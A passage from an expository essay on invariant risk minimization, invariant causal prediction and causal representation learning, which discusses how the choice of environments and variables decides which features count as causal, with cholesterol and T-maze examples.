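Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, showed how much such choices matter. They had both helped invent invariant risk minimization, and they compared it with ordinary training and seven other methods on seven collections of images. They trained 45,900 networks, holding out one environment at a time for testing. When they chose the settings using only data from the training environments, ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy, invariant risk minimization 66.0%, and the best of the nine methods 67.2%.

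On Colored MNIST, ordinary training scored 52.0% and invariant risk minimization scored 51.8%, averaged over the three possible held-out environments. Invariant risk minimization did better, 70.2% to 58.5%, only when the researchers chose the settings using data from the test environment. That gain isn't much use to someone who has to act before seeing the test environment.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attributed the strength of ordinary training partly to larger networks and partly to *data augmentation*, or random changes to the training images. For most collections, they cropped, flipped and recolored the images, and turned some gray. They describe augmentation as a way of removing features, but it also involves deciding by hand which features are spurious. Anyone who randomizes the colors has already judged that color shouldn't matter. In these experiments, that judgment was at least as useful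 as trying to learn invariances from the environments.

In partial defense of the method, most of the collections gave it little room to improve on ordinary training. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, showed that its advantage depends on why a feature correlates with the label. If the relation between the whole input and the label is the same everywhere, and only the mix of inputs changes, both methods approach the same solution and need similar amounts of data. If the misleading feature is an effect of the label, or shares a hidden cause with it, ordinary training remains biased even with unlimited data, while invariant risk minimization can come close to the right predictor, at least for the linear and polynomial models they studied.

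They tested this on four versions of Colored MNIST. When the correlation came only from selecting which digit and color pairs to include, neither method was clearly better. Invariant risk minimization did better on the other three, where color was an effect of the label, shared a cause with it, or both. With only a shared cause, though, its error rate was 45%, well below the 70% for ordinary training but only slightly below the 50% for guessing.

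People usually label photographs by looking at the object, so the background adds no information about the label once the object is clear. Arjovsky and colleagues themselves suggested that ordinary training should do well on such problems. Poor results on photographs therefore don't rule out a real advantage for invariant risk minimization on other problems, such as predicting a biopsy result from an X-ray.

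### Adding an information bottleneck

Ordinary training can still fail on photographs, and stability doesn't explain how to fix it. In *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) analyze a case in which one binary feature fully determines the label and another only tends to agree with it. Suppose a classifier gives the first feature a weight of 2 and the second a weight of 1, and answers "yes" if the weighted total is at least 1.5. It makes no errors on any combination of zeros and ones, so it is optimal in every training environment and passes the invariance constraint. But if the second feature takes the value 5 in a new environment, the classifier always answers "yes". No number of training environments limited to zeros and ones would expose this problem.

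Their remedy is an *information bottleneck*, a preference for representations that retain as little information as possible while still predicting well. In practice, they penalize the variance of the network's output. The table gives their test accuracies in percent. In the selection version of Colored MNIST, the shape fully determines the label.

| Data | Ordinary training | Invariance penalty | Bottleneck | Both |
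|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, selection | 60.3 | 61.5 | 71.8 | 71.8 |
| Colored MNIST, original | 16.8 | 67.0 | 50.2 | 67.7 |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife photographs) | 49.8 | 54.6 | 56.4 | 54.1 |
| COCO (everyday objects) | 22.7 | 18.5 | 31.7 | 25.1 |

Combining the bottleneck with the invariance penalty is the safest choice when the type of problem is unknown. But on both collections of photographs, the bottleneck did better without the penalty.

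Preferring less information favors simple features, which need not be causes. Ahuja and colleagues give an example where the label depends on two causes jointly, but a single effect of the label predicts it more accurately. The bottleneck alone would favor the effect, and only the invariance constraint excludes it. The researchers also prove a limit for linear classification. If the invariant features cleanly separate the two classes in the training data, several boundaries fit the data equally well, and no algorithm can guarantee the best achievable accuracy on new examples that fall between those boundaries.

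### Large pretrained models

These experiments date from 2019 to 2021 and used image classifiers that are small by current standards, so they don't show how the method works on today's large pretrained models. Recent work has adopted the idea more than it has tested it. In June 2026, Cheng et al. wrote in *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation* that invariant risk minimization and related methods were designed mainly for classifying images or tabular data, and that nobody had adapted them to text-generating models trained with LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small number of added parameters.

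That may understate the interest in the objective itself. *Generalizable Multimodal Large Language Model Editing via Invariant Trajectory Learning* (2026) builds on it to edit models that handle both images and text. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) uses it to explain why training a language model on varied examples of faulty reasoning can improve its performance on unfamiliar problems. In that account, the body of the model is the representation, and the final layer, which chooses the next word, is the classifier. This explanation doesn't test whether adding the invariance constraint would help. The environments are categories of reasoning error, and changing the categories would change which features the objective treats as stable.

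## Which changes of environment count

Whether a relation is stable depends on the set of environments considered, and someone has to choose that set. If a designer can make the floor of the T-maze substantive or spurious by deciding which mazes to include, then the causal criterion still depends on a judgment about which features matter, and the designer makes that judgment when choosing the mazes.

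### Stable relations that are not causal

Direct causes have a stable relation to the target under the interventions that invariant causal prediction allows, but not every stable relation is causal. Suppose researchers vary the length of the maze's corridor, the lighting and the agent's starting point, but always let the same hidden coin toss determine both the floor and the pill's location. In every maze, the pill is then on the left when the floor is sand, although the floor has no effect on the pill. Recording more such mazes won't help the researchers distinguish the floor from a real cause of the pill's location. They need a maze in which something disturbs the link from the toss to the floor or to the pill.

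In *The Information-Theoretic Imperative and Compression Efficiency*, Dittrich and Kinne (2025) list other stable relations that needn't be causal. For example, camera artifacts or image labelers' conventions can persist throughout a collection of data sets and predict the labels well. They theorize that pressure to compress data leads both brains and neural networks to favor stable relations. They expect these relations to match causal mechanisms only if the environments change the mechanisms more or less one at a time, and they treat whether real environments do so as an empirical question. Their practical test is to disturb the suspected mechanism and the accompanying correlations separately, but that requires some idea of which changes affect the mechanism and which affect the correlations.

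### One data set, two answers

Even environments that differ in the right way are no help if nobody recorded which environment each case came from. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) show this in *ZIN* with two binary features, X1 and X2, and a binary label Y. Either of two processes could have produced their data. In the descriptions below, a variable that doesn't copy another takes the opposite value.

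- **Process A:** X1 is the toss of a fair coin. Y copies X1 with probability 0.75. X2 copies Y with probability 0.8 in environment 1 and 0.9 in environment 2.
- **Process B:** X2 is the toss of a fair coin. Y copies X2 with probability 0.85. X1 copies Y with probability 0.8 in environment 1 and 0.7 in environment 2.

In process A, X1 is the cause of the label and the invariant feature, while X2 is an effect whose reliability changes. In process B, they swap roles. Half of the data come from each environment, which gives these probabilities:

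| Features that match Y | A, env. 1 | A, env. 2 | B, env. 1 | B, env. 2 | Pooled, A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.600 | 0.675 | 0.680 | 0.595 | 0.6375 |
| Only X1 | 0.150 | 0.075 | 0.120 | 0.105 | 0.1125 |
| Only X2 | 0.200 | 0.225 | 0.170 | 0.255 | 0.2125 |
| Neither | 0.050 | 0.025 | 0.030 | 0.045 | 0.0375 |

The pooled probabilities are the same for both processes, so no amount of pooled data is enough to identify the invariant feature. It is easy to identify if we also record which environment each example came from, because only the invariant feature matches the label equally often in both environments.

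Someone who can choose how to divide the cases into environments can make either X1 or X2 stable using the same cases. To make X1 stable, they would assign to environment 1 a random 8/17 of the cases where X2 matches the label and a random two-thirds of the cases where it doesn't, and assign the rest to environment 2. This produces exactly the two environments in process A. Dividing the cases by whether X1 matches the label, with fractions of 8/15 and 2/5, produces the environments in process B and makes X2 stable instead.

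Lin and colleagues prove that this example generalizes. For essentially any distribution generated in this general way, another process gives the same distribution but has different invariant features, at least one of which is spurious under the original process. Identifying the invariant features therefore requires either a record of the environments or an assumption about them, in addition to the pooled data.

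### Inferring the environments

Some methods make that assumption without stating it. *Environment inference for invariant learning* (Elliot Creager and colleagues, 2021) trains an ordinary predictor, uses it to divide the data into environments, and then looks for features that are stable across them. This works only if the ordinary predictor relied mainly on spurious features.

Lin and colleagues tested the method on two sets of colored digits. One was the usual Colored MNIST, which follows process A, with shape as X1 and color as X2. The other followed process B, so color caused the label and shape was only correlated with it. In both test sets, the spurious feature matched the label 10% of the time. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

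| Method | Shape is invariant | Color is invariant |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| Inferred environments | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| Invariant risk minimization, true environments | 66.4 | 84.7 |
| Training on the invariant feature alone | 72.1 | 85.0 |

In both sets of training data, color matched the label 85% of the time and shape 75%, and ordinary training relied heavily on color both times. Environment inference in effect treated color as spurious because it was the easier feature to use. That was correct for the first set but badly wrong for the second, where the method did little better than the 10% that shape alone would give. Invariant risk minimization succeeded on both because the true partition gave it the information that environment inference lacked. The researchers could provide that partition only because they had built the data and knew which feature they had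 made unreliable.

Their own method, ZIN, infers the environments from an additional variable Z, such as the time or place of each observation. It looks for features that remain stable even under the division by Z that is least favorable to them. Under some technical assumptions, it finds the invariant features if and only if Z meets two conditions:

- Given the invariant features, Z provides no further information about the label.
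- For every spurious feature, some division by Z makes its relation to the label vary.

The first condition rules out any Z that is an effect of the label or a direct cause of it. The researchers found that violating this condition lowered accuracy when they classified land cover from satellite data, training on other continents and testing on Africa. Ordinary training gave 58.3% accuracy, dividing the data by climate gave 62.5%, and dividing it by location gave 66.1%. They attributed the lower accuracy of climate compared with location to the fact that climate itself helps to predict land cover.

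Results on photographs of faces are harder to reconcile with the theory. The task was to recognize smiling, which was correlated with gender in the training data. The researchers used up to seven annotations of each face as Z. The method did best with all seven, reaching 67.3% accuracy on the hardest test data, compared with 47.6% for ordinary training. But one of the seven was high cheekbones, and a smile plausibly raises the cheeks, which would make that annotation an effect of the label and therefore a forbidden choice for Z. Perhaps the other annotations compensated for it, or perhaps the conditions matter less in practice than in the proof.

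### Degrees of invariance

A record of environments doesn't show whether they were the right ones to compare. The philosopher James Woodward has worked on a version of this problem for causal claims in general. In *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation* (2006), he uses "invariance" only for whether a relation holds under interventions on the cause itself. He calls a causal claim *sensitive* if it would fail under changes in background conditions, meaning factors other than the cause and the effect.

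In his main example, Suzy throws a rock at a bottle and the bottle shatters. It would still have shattered in a slightly stronger wind, or if she had thrown a moment later. Suppose instead that Billy has promised to throw a rock if and only if Suzy scratches her nose. She scratches it, he throws, and the bottle shatters. Her scratching also made a difference to the bottle, but it would have had no effect without the promise, so this relation is much more sensitive to background changes. *Invariance and Distinctions Within Causation* separates whether X causes Y at all, which seems to need a yes or no answer, from how stable the relation is against background changes, which is a matter of degree.

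How sensitive a causal relation is depends on which changes one considers. Woodward imagines a genotype that produces a certain trait only if the average temperature is between 15°C and 18°C during the first week of prenatal development. The relation is sensitive if other temperatures are common where the organism lives. In other cases people rely on a looser sense of which changes are far-fetched. Suzy's throw would not have broken the bottle if a steel barrier had been in front of it, but few people would call the throw a sensitive cause for that reason. The relevant changes also vary by discipline. Economists worry if a generalization fails when prices or information change, but not if it would fail after surgery on the buyers' brains.

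The choice of environments can also have moral weight. *Woodward on Invariance across Background Conditions* describes a deeply racist society that denies schooling to people with dark skin, who are therefore illiterate. Dark skin leads to illiteracy there, but only because of how other people respond to it. Skin color is a stable predictor of illiteracy if the environments all come from that society, but not if they include societies that educate everyone.

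Woodward accepts that judgments about which changes count reflect human interests. He replies partly that he is describing how people actually reason about causes, and that they may largely agree. His more useful suggestion is to state the set of changes and judge invariance relative to it. Two people who disagree about whether a steel barrier is far-fetched can still agree that the bottle would survive behind one.

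Once the set of environments is fixed, whether a relation is stable across it is a fact about the world, so invariance is not only a matter of opinion. This helps less in deciding how a system *ought* to behave, because two designers can each be right about their own set of mazes and still disagree about whether the agent should ignore the floor.

### Mechanisms that cannot vary separately

There is no point in choosing a set of changes that nobody can make. Cartwright (2001), in *Modularity*, illustrates her doubts about independent mechanisms with a toaster. When the toast is done, a lever moves forward, pushing the rack open and breaking the electrical circuit. The rack is bolted to the lever, so nothing can move the rack separately while the toaster is intact.

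In working toasters, the break in the circuit is as reliable a sign of the moving rack as the lever is, so we can't tell from invariance which of the two pushes the rack, though anyone who looks inside can see the bolts. One could unbolt the rack, but Cartwright considers the bolts part of what makes the object this kind of toaster, with these causal laws, rather than another cause within it. She also imagines a device sealed in a vacuum so that nobody can reach one part without disturbing all the others. If causation required separate control, either such a device would be impossible or its parts wouldn't affect one another, and she finds both conclusions odd.

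Researchers often don't need to control each factor separately. Taking a medicine puts a drug in the body, but it also makes patients feel cared for and hopeful. Doctors usually compare patients who take the drug with a control group given a placebo that should raise hope equally, which balances out the effect of those feelings. Researchers could also account for that effect if they knew its size.

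In that paper, Cartwright argues against the strong form of modularity, in which every effect has a separate cause. She sets aside the weaker idea that the law for one effect could have been different while the other laws stayed the same, though she sees no reason to think that it always holds either. Replacing a single equation in a structural causal model relies on an assumption closer to the weaker idea.

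Woodward had defended modularity with Daniel Hausman. In *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition*, Hausman and Woodward (2004) replied to a later set of Cartwright's comments. They were unpersuaded by some of her criticisms, but conceded that she had exposed gaps in their argument and reconstructed it. The argument concerned the *causal Markov condition*, which says roughly that once a variable's direct causes are known, only its effects carry further information about it. In *From metaphysics to method*, Cartwright (2006) answered that their proof was invalid. She added that its premise was about which relations pass a certain test for causation, and didn't require that causes can be used to manipulate their effects.

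Woodward later took a more moderate position, treating modularity as a matter of degree. Woodward (2021), in *Causation and Mechanisms in Biology*, discusses when it fails. This concession matters more for the causal criterion than the dispute over the proof does, because if two features can't vary separately, no environment can show which of them is substantive, however much data we collect.

### Three ways to fix the set

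Including every physically possible intervention would avoid having to choose among them, but hardly any everyday causal relation would survive them all, since they include steel barriers and poisonous pills. Requiring a relation to hold under only *some* possible conditions is too weak, because Suzy's nose-scratching would then qualify as a way to break bottles. Peters and colleagues propose a requirement between these two, which excludes interventions on the target and on hidden confounders, but applying it requires knowing which changes those are. As with the poisoned pills, the answer can depend on the variables in the model.

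A more practical choice is the range of settings in which people expect to use the system. Choraria, Ferwana and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Features via Partial Invariance*, show what this can gain. In their example,

y = x₁ + c·x₂ + noise,

where c is 1 in some environments and −1 in others. Both x₁ and x₂ are causes of y everywhere, but x₂ has opposite effects in the two groups. A predictor that must be stable across all the environments can use only x₁. If the designers know that they will use the system only where c = 1, they can look for stability within that group and keep x₂ as well. Since x₁, x₂ and the noise have equal variance within each environment, this halves the error variance. The researchers have in mind cases such as words whose connotations differ between communities. They rely on background information to choose the group, because the cost of searching for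 it blindly grows exponentially with the number of environments.

Choosing environments by expected use is reasonable, and it explains why economists can ignore brain surgery. But the answer then depends on a forecast and on the designers' purposes. If the floor and the pill are paired as usual in every maze the agent will ever run, the floor is as stable as the pill, so stability gives no reason to follow the pill instead. The designers might still prefer that the agent follow the pill, perhaps because they don't fully trust the forecast. In that case they are considering a wider set of environments than the one they expect.

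The remaining option uses causal knowledge that people often already have. Peters and colleagues show that one can split a single dataset into environments using any variable known not to be a direct or indirect effect of the target. Given its direct causes, the target has the same distribution in every such environment, so the method's guarantee against false causes still holds. A variable whose value was fixed before the target's is a safe choice. For instance, the year a house was built can't be an effect of its sale price decades later.

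The pooled data from processes A and B show why this condition is essential. Suppose an analyst splits the data into two groups by the value of X2. When X1 is 1, Y is also 1 in 94% of cases with X2 = 1 but in only 35% of cases with X2 = 0, so X1 looks unstable. X2 passes the test because it has a single value within each group, so its relation to Y cannot differ between groups. Given enough data, invariant causal prediction would report X2 as the only identified cause. This is correct if process B generated the data. If process A did, X2 is an effect of Y, and the method has chosen it over the true cause, X1. The numbers are identical in both cases, so the analyst has to know beforehand whether X2 is an effect of Y.

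### Whether the circle is vicious

This option therefore uses causal knowledge to find causal knowledge. Woodward's theory, which explains causation in terms of interventions, is similarly circular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an intervention as an "appropriately exogenous causal process", so the explanation already contains the idea of a cause. Many critics consider the circularity fatal, according to a seminar abstract from Stockholm University. Woodward responds that he isn't trying to reduce causation to something else, and that the theory is useful for causal reasoning.

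The same response works for dividing data, within limits. The circle would be vicious if finding out whether X1 causes Y required already knowing whether it does. But dividing the data by date requires knowing only that the target didn't affect the date, and it can lead to conclusions about many other variables. Invariance also isn't the only method that needs prior causal knowledge. Cartwright points out that, whether or not a system is modular, testing one factor's effect on another by varying it requires a good deal of causal knowledge, including what else the manipulation might affect. The circle is still a real obstacle for anyone who hopes to define "substantive" without using causal ideas.

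A safe division may still be uninformative. For example, splitting the data by date can't expose a correlation that lasted throughout the period, as ZIN's second condition implies. The choice of dividing variable therefore still matters, but in invariant causal prediction it mainly affects how much the method finds. Two analysts who use different safe divisions may identify different causes, but neither will list a feature that isn't a cause, as long as the method's other assumptions hold and the tests make no errors. They can combine their divisions, since additional environments can only lengthen the list. Invariant risk minimization lacks this protection against non-causes, since it may use an effect of the target.

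## Which variables the criterion is applied to

An invariance test requires someone to choose both the environments and the variables that describe each situation. A relation can be stable under one set of variables and unstable under another, even when the cases and the environments are the same. Whether a feature counts as substantive may therefore depend on what people chose to measure.

### Total cholesterol

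*Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (Spirtes and Scheines, 2004) gives a hypothetical example in which researchers conclude that high cholesterol causes heart disease and recommend cholesterol-lowering diets. The researchers don't know that total cholesterol has two parts, LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it. The diets change LDL and HDL in different proportions, so experiments with the diets give conflicting results. Spirtes and Scheines call a manipulation *ambiguous* when setting a variable does not determine the values of the underlying causes.

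Suppose, in arbitrary units, that risk = LDL − HDL. Raising total cholesterol by 10 raises the risk by 10 if the whole increase is LDL, and lowers it by 10 if the whole increase is HDL, so we can't calculate the risk from the total alone. If we treat LDL and HDL as separate variables, the same equation holds however the total changed.

The two philosophers' own version uses probabilities. LDL is high in 40% of people and HDL in 20%, independently of each other, and total cholesterol is "medium" when exactly one of them is high. The chance of heart disease is 80% if only LDL is high and 10% if only HDL is, so 61% of people with medium total cholesterol have heart disease. In a second population, the 40% and 20% are swapped, but the 80% and 10% stay the same. Total cholesterol has the same distribution as before, but only 29% of people with a medium total have heart disease.

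A randomized trial wouldn't expose the problem, because it would give one number without revealing that the number depends on how the trial happened to change cholesterol. Standard algorithms for finding causes can also give wrong answers. In the same example, HDL causes a second disease and LDL a third. These two diseases are independent, but both correlate with total cholesterol, a pattern that ordinarily means the total causes neither. An algorithm that assumes changing the total is an unambiguous manipulation therefore reports that it has no effect on the second disease. Yet raising the total by raising HDL increases the chance of that disease from 20% to 90%. An algorithm that allows for ambiguous manipulations reports instead that it can't determine the effect.

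Splitting the total isn't the only way to get a stable relation. Keeping the total and adding one suitable variable also works:

| Variables | Relation | Effect of raising the total while the other variable stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Total and LDL | risk = 2 × LDL − total | Lowers risk |
| Total and HDL | risk = total − 2 × HDL | Raises risk |
| Total and difference (LDL − HDL) | risk = difference | None |

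All three equations are exact, hold in every population and give the same risk for every patient. But total cholesterol is protective in the first, harmful in the second and irrelevant in the third. These results are consistent, because raising the total while LDL stays fixed means raising HDL. A variable is therefore substantive or spurious only relative to the other variables on the list. This matters little in practice, since a doctor who responds correctly to patients under one of these descriptions does so under all of them. It becomes a problem when someone asks whether the doctor *ought* to respond to total cholesterol and expects an answer that doesn't depend on the other variables.

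### Learning the variables from raw data

*Causal representation learning* tries to recover a suitable list of variables from raw data. Schölkopf and colleagues write the observations as

X = G(S₁, …, Sₙ),

where X might be an image, the S's are the causal variables and G is the unknown process that turns them into pixels. The task is to work back from X to the S's and to the causal relations between them.

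Most changes in the world alter only a few mechanisms at a time, so one clue to the right variables is that such changes should alter few of them. When a finger moves and a block falls, many pixels change but only two objects change position. By this standard, LDL and HDL are the better variables for describing patients if a drug lowers only LDL, because the drug would change both their total and their difference. If a drug lowered LDL and HDL equally, the total and the difference would be better, because only the total would change. Schölkopf and colleagues accept this kind of dependence, writing that the variables a system can extract, and how fine-grained they are, depend on the interventions and distribution shifts available to it.

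Researchers distinguish several degrees of success, of which two matter most here:

- Variables are *identifiable up to permutation and rescaling* if each recovered variable is one of the true variables multiplied by a nonzero constant. Only the order and the units remain unknown. For example, the method might return 0.5 × HDL and −3 × LDL.
- A group of variables is *block-identifiable* if the recovered group equals h(true group) for some invertible function h. It then contains all the information in the true group and nothing else, but the variables within it may be mixed together.

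The total and the difference recover the block made up of LDL and HDL, so block-identifiability can't determine which row of the table to use.

Looking for factors that vary independently is not enough to identify the true variables, although researchers initially hoped it would be. Suppose that LDL and HDL are independent and normally distributed, on scales where each has mean 0 and variance 1. Their total and difference, each divided by √2, then have the same properties, so either pair could have produced any given collection of blood samples. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that for any two or more independent factors with a probability density, normal or not, there are infinitely many recodings that have the same distribution but in which every new variable depends on every old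 one. Unlabeled data look the same either way, so no method can tell which version is right without further assumptions.

They also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven sets of images. The random starting point and the training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no way to pick out the good models without the true labels. The theorem doesn't rule out that real data have structure a method could exploit, but someone has to assume what that structure is.

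### What interventions and paired views add

An intervention can distinguish between the two descriptions of cholesterol. Suppose a change of diet raises the variance of LDL from 1 to 4 and doesn't affect HDL. LDL and HDL are still independent, but the total and the difference now have a correlation of 0.6, because both vary mostly with LDL. If we know that the diet acted on a single variable and that the variables don't affect one another, we can rule out the total and the difference.

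Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing*, proved a much more general result. The hidden variables may affect one another, and the process that turns them into observations may be almost any smooth function that loses no information. In return, the theorem needs these assumptions:

- The hidden variables follow linear equations with Gaussian noise.
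- Each intervention acts on one hidden variable, and every hidden variable is the target of at least one.
- The interventions are *perfect*, which means that they cut the target off from its usual causes.

The data then determine the hidden variables up to permutation and rescaling, along with the causal graph and the target of each intervention. The third assumption is essential because if the interventions only weaken or alter the influence of the usual causes, the data determine neither the variables nor the full graph, even when the observations are a linear mixture. The survey *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025) describes one result that does not need the linear equations but requires at least two perfect interventions on every hidden variable.

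Few people can intervene separately on every hidden variable in a photograph, but they can easily make two versions of the same photograph. von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, studied what such pairs reveal. They define *content* as whatever is the same in both versions and *style* as whatever may differ. Content may influence style, but not the reverse. Their method trains a network g to minimize

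E‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x)),

where x and x̃ are the two versions and H is entropy, a measure of how much the output varies across the data set. The first term penalizes any dependence on style, since style sometimes differs within a pair. The second stops the network from satisfying the first by giving every image the same output, and it rewards keeping all of the content.

The solution provably block-identifies the content, given unlimited data, a smooth and invertible image-generating process, and a probability density that is positive almost everywhere. Every style variable must also have some chance of changing, alone or with others, and the network's output size must equal the number of content variables.

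Content here means whatever the person who made the pairs left unchanged. The researchers demonstrated this with computer-generated images of seven kinds of object under a colored spotlight. The table shows how well they could recover three properties from the trained network's output, where 1 is perfect.

| Difference between the two versions | Kind of object | Object color | Background color |
|---|---|---|---|
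| Colors distorted | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Large crops | 0.28 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Small crops and colors distorted | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.02 |

When small crops were the only transformation, the network kept the background color and almost nothing about the object, like a cow detector that has learned only the grass. Distorting the colors as well made it possible to recover the kind of object perfectly. The choice of transformations is again a human judgment, which the researchers say is arguably a weak form of supervision.

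### Invariances that need not be causal

Pairs of images and interventions on hidden variables look like different kinds of evidence, and researchers have usually explained their value in causal terms. Yao, Rancati and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle*, argue that the causal terms are often unnecessary. They derive 30 existing identification results from a single framework, in which some block of hidden variables has a property that stays the same across a known group of data sets. The property differs from one method to another:

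- With paired views, the block has the same values in both views.
- With an intervention, every variable that isn't downstream of the target has the same distribution as before.
- With data over time, the block depends on the previous moment in the same way.
- With invariant risk minimization and its relatives, the prediction error based on the block is the same in every environment.

The main theorem is that a representation block-identifies the variables if it preserves the relevant property and keeps all the information in the block. The theorem also requires that any function that depends on a variable outside the block must break the invariance. This condition excludes cases like the one in which two unstable features had a stable sum across both training environments. It is hard to check because it concerns unobserved variables. Variables that no invariance covers are generally not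 identifiable.

The invariance doesn't have to come from a possible intervention. To show this, Yao and colleagues simulated three variables in a chain, z₁ → z₂ → z₃, and mixed them with a nonlinear function. Then, in what they call a "nintervention", they replaced z₂ with fresh values from a different distribution but let z₃ keep depending on the *old* values of z₂. A real intervention on z₂ should affect z₃, because z₂ causes z₃, but here the distribution of z₃ stays exactly the same.

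They then trained a network to find a representation that has the same distribution before and after the change, using a technique from earlier work on interventions. The network's output recovered z₁ with a score of 0.86 and z₃ with 0.87, but z₂ with only 0.07, where 1 means perfect recovery. This is roughly what the theorem predicts, even though the change made no causal sense.

This was a small simulation, so the theorem is stronger evidence than the experiment. Together they undermine the idea that causality selects the variables the causal criterion is then applied to. Suppose someone collects sets of T-maze recordings in which the distribution of the pill's location changes between sets while the floor's distribution stays the same. If the theorem's conditions hold, a network trained to preserve what stays the same will recover the floor and discard the pill's location. The network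 will have correctly identified a real variable, but a pill-seeking agent needs the pill's location.

Causal knowledge is still often the reason to expect an invariance, since data contain interventions only if someone performed them. Yao and colleagues also separate finding the variables from finding the causal graph that connects them, and finding the graph often does require causal assumptions, such as real interventions.

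The approach is also useful in practice to people who know which invariance they want. In one application, biologists had filmed groups of three ants to learn whether exposure to a chemical changed how often the ants groomed each other. A network had to recognize grooming in every frame, including in videos that nobody had labeled. With ordinary training, the average error in the estimated effect of the chemical was as large as the effect. Penalizing differences in the network's error rate between videos cut the average error to about 20% of the effect, although too strong a penalty made the results worse.

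### Identifiability in large models

Recent work applies these ideas to language models, where the choice of variables is especially unclear. Researchers often use *sparse autoencoders*, which break down a model's internal activity into a large set of features, only a few of them active at once. Many are easy to interpret. For example, one might be active mainly in text about a particular city. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that a set of features can be interpretable without being unique or identifiable. The paper says identifiability is about what is "invariantly recoverable, not about what entities exist". On this view, even a successful identification result doesn't show that a model's features are the only correct way to divide up its activity.

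*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) concerns reward models, which score a language model's answers during training according to what people are likely to prefer. The method splits the representation of a prompt and its answer into factors relevant to the reward and spurious factors. A theorem guarantees that the method recovers the relevant factors as a block, up to an invertible transformation, if the environments vary enough and the recovered factors are statistically independent of the environment and contain just the information needed.

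The second condition requires the representation to be independent of the environment, so if one environment contains better answers than another, the representation can't include answer quality. The method can separate quality from length, for example, only if the answers differ in length across environments but are equal in quality. Whoever assembles the environments has to ensure this, which requires some prior idea of what quality is.

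Many variables that people care about are discrete, such as whether the pill is on the left or the right, while much of the theory assumes continuous ones. *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026) treats the discrete case. For data with the structure it assumes, it identifies the hidden variables up to permutation alone, a stronger form of identification that removes one source of arbitrariness. This is plausible because a variable with two values can't be gradually stretched or rotated into another, the way LDL and HDL can be rotated into their total and difference. The basic guarantee is *generic*, meaning it holds for all parameter values except a negligible set. A guarantee without exceptions requires further conditions on how the hidden variables connect to the observations. Each observation must also depend on only a few hidden variables.

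### Do good variables depend on a purpose?

Philosophers have approached the same problem by asking what makes one set of variables better than another. Woodward proposed seven criteria in 2016, which Rice (2024), in *A Model-Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice*, lists. In brief, one should prefer variables that

1. are clear targets for interventions;
2. have unambiguous effects on the other variables of interest when someone manipulates them;
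3. can, in principle, be manipulated independently of one another;
4. satisfy the causal Markov condition;
5. allow relations that are as close to deterministic as possible;
6. take part in relations that are stable across background conditions;
7. give a causal graph that represents the dependencies accurately.

The second criterion rules out explaining heart disease by total cholesterol alone, but not by the total together with the difference between LDL and HDL. Raising LDL and HDL by 5 each raises the total by 10 and leaves the difference unchanged, so the total and the difference do well on the first three criteria, and their relation to risk is as exact and stable as that of LDL and HDL.

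The fourth criterion can distinguish the pair LDL and HDL from the pair total and difference. If LDL and HDL vary independently but by different amounts, the total and the difference are correlated even though neither causes the other, and a graph containing only those two can't explain the correlation. The other two diseases are also a reason to choose LDL and HDL, since each disease then has one cause instead of two. These facts about cholesterol and disease don't depend on what anyone prefers to measure, so the choice isn't a matter of taste.

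The criteria presuppose a purpose. In a passage that Rice quotes, Woodward places variable choice "within a means/ends framework", where the end is causal explanation. Once the end is fixed, which variables serve it is largely a factual question. In a second version of Spirtes and Scheines's example, the chance of heart disease depends only on total cholesterol, whichever part is high. Total cholesterol is then a good variable for studying heart disease, but still a bad one for studying the disease that HDL causes. Dong (2022), in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, concludes more generally that a variable is suitable or unsuitable only relative to the effect under study, and calls the choice "highly pragmatic".

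This kind of relativity does little harm to the causal criterion, because a goal already specifies the effect of interest. A more serious worry is that a goal may not determine how finely to divide the variables. A pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red will peck at a scarlet card, and the card's being red seems to explain this better than its being scarlet does. Woodward's reason is that a good explanation cites a cause that is just enough for the effect. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's "Variables Problem"*, objects that his theory doesn't constrain the variables enough for this to work. If the only colors in the model are scarlet and blue, scarlet fits the pecking perfectly. And if a single variable may combine unrelated causes, the theory can favor an explanation so general that it is nearly empty, such as "something happened to the pigeon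 that makes pigeons peck."

For a trained agent, the set of possible test situations helps determine which variables to use. If the tests will include crimson cards, a description that allows only scarlet and blue cards is inadequate, because it can't represent the difference between pecking at red and pecking at scarlet. But the choice of variables then depends on the choice of test environments.

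Rice's main objection is that modelers can rarely choose the best variables. They are limited to the measurements, data and mathematical techniques they have, a constraint he calls the "tyranny of availability". The variables in a successful model may therefore be only the best of those available. The same applies to a learned representation, whose variables depend on the interventions and paired views used to train it. An alternative is to compare whole situations without naming variables, treating two situations as equivalent if every action brings the same reward and consequences in both.

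## Changes that alter which action is best

Comparing whole situations avoids the puzzle about total cholesterol. Two patients for whom every treatment has the same results belong in the same group, whichever list of variables the doctor uses.

### Situations that are alike for every action

*Bisimulation* makes this comparison exact. It applies to a *Markov decision process*, in which an agent repeatedly observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The reward and the chance of reaching each new state depend only on the current state and the action. Two states are bisimilar if, for every action, they have

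- the same expected reward, and
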